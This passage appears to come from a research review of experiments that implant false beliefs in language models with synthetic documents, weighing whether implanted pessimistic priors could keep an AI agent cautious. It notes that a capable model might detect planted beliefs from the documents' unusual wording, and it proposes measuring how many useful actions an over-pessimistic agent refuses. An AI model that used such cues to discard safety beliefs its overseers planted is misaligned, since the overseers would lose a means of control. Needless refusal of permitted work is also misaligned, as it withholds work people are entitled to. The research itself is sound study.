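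In tests with Qwen3-32B and six false statements, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did almost nothing to help the models reach the correct answer. One model's reasoning included the common recommendation of 350°F for cakes, but the model still chose 450°F. Models that settled on an answer early in their reasoning rarely changed it.

Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were much more fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues looked inside a smaller model for a simple pattern that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one for most of the false statements, but not for any about events after the model's training data ended, or for three of the five about earlier events that could plausibly have happened.

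This broadly fits Armstrong's advice that a false belief should change an agent's expectations about the future but not its beliefs about the past. A model's training data can't directly contradict the claim that an untried action will lead to a large loss, so that claim might persist better than a false claim about gravity. But some of the false statements about recent events were already quite plausible to the original model, so they persisted partly because they conflicted little with what it had already learned.

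A belief also seems to need its own training to last. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the researchers trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of its instructions, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the beliefs did not withstand repeated objections in conversation and were weaker than those of comparison models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

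These experiments challenged the models' beliefs with arguments, but a Bayesian agent's caution has to last as the agent gains experience. Nobody showed the models hundreds of safe trials of an action they feared, and the networks did not change during the tests. Further training on accurate records might remove an implanted fear quickly, or the model might dismiss those records as it dismissed good arguments, in which case the belief would work more like a prohibition than a prior.

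The Golden Handcuffs agent also needs a belief with the right strength, such as a 0.3% chance of a very large loss. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they note that safety uses may need larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about values. Their results leave open whether a model could learn a small probability from documents and weigh it correctly when choosing actions. They found some signs that implanting beliefs this way works better on larger models, and that it still works on models that know about the method. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a capable model might use this to work out which of its beliefs someone had planted.

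### Tests with Bayesian agents

Two experiments from 2026 do use agents with explicit Bayesian beliefs. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, an agent plans with a posterior over how its environment works. The researchers made it more cautious by adding a rule that checks whether an action's chance of leading straight to an unsafe state exceeds a limit. This reduced safety violations by about 13% after 40 rounds of training. The researchers did not distort the prior.

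Aryal and colleagues varied a Bayesian agent's prior and compared the agent with their infra-Bayesian agent. Each world was either safe or risky. In one condition, most worlds were risky, and the Bayesian agent correctly gave a risky world a probability of 0.99. It behaved almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent, which used no such probability. In another condition, the Bayesian agent gave a risky world a probability of only 0.01, so it was far too confident that its world was safe.

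That experiment tests a prior that is wrong in the dangerous direction. Researchers could test deliberate pessimism by reversing the error, giving a risky world a probability of 0.99 when every world is safe and adding a loss that never occurs in any of them. They could then count how many useful actions the agent refuses and how many safe demonstrations it takes to change its beliefs. Some of the unfamiliar actions would also have to cause harm that the reward doesn't register, so that the test could show whether the caution prevents enough harm to justify the useful actions it rules out.
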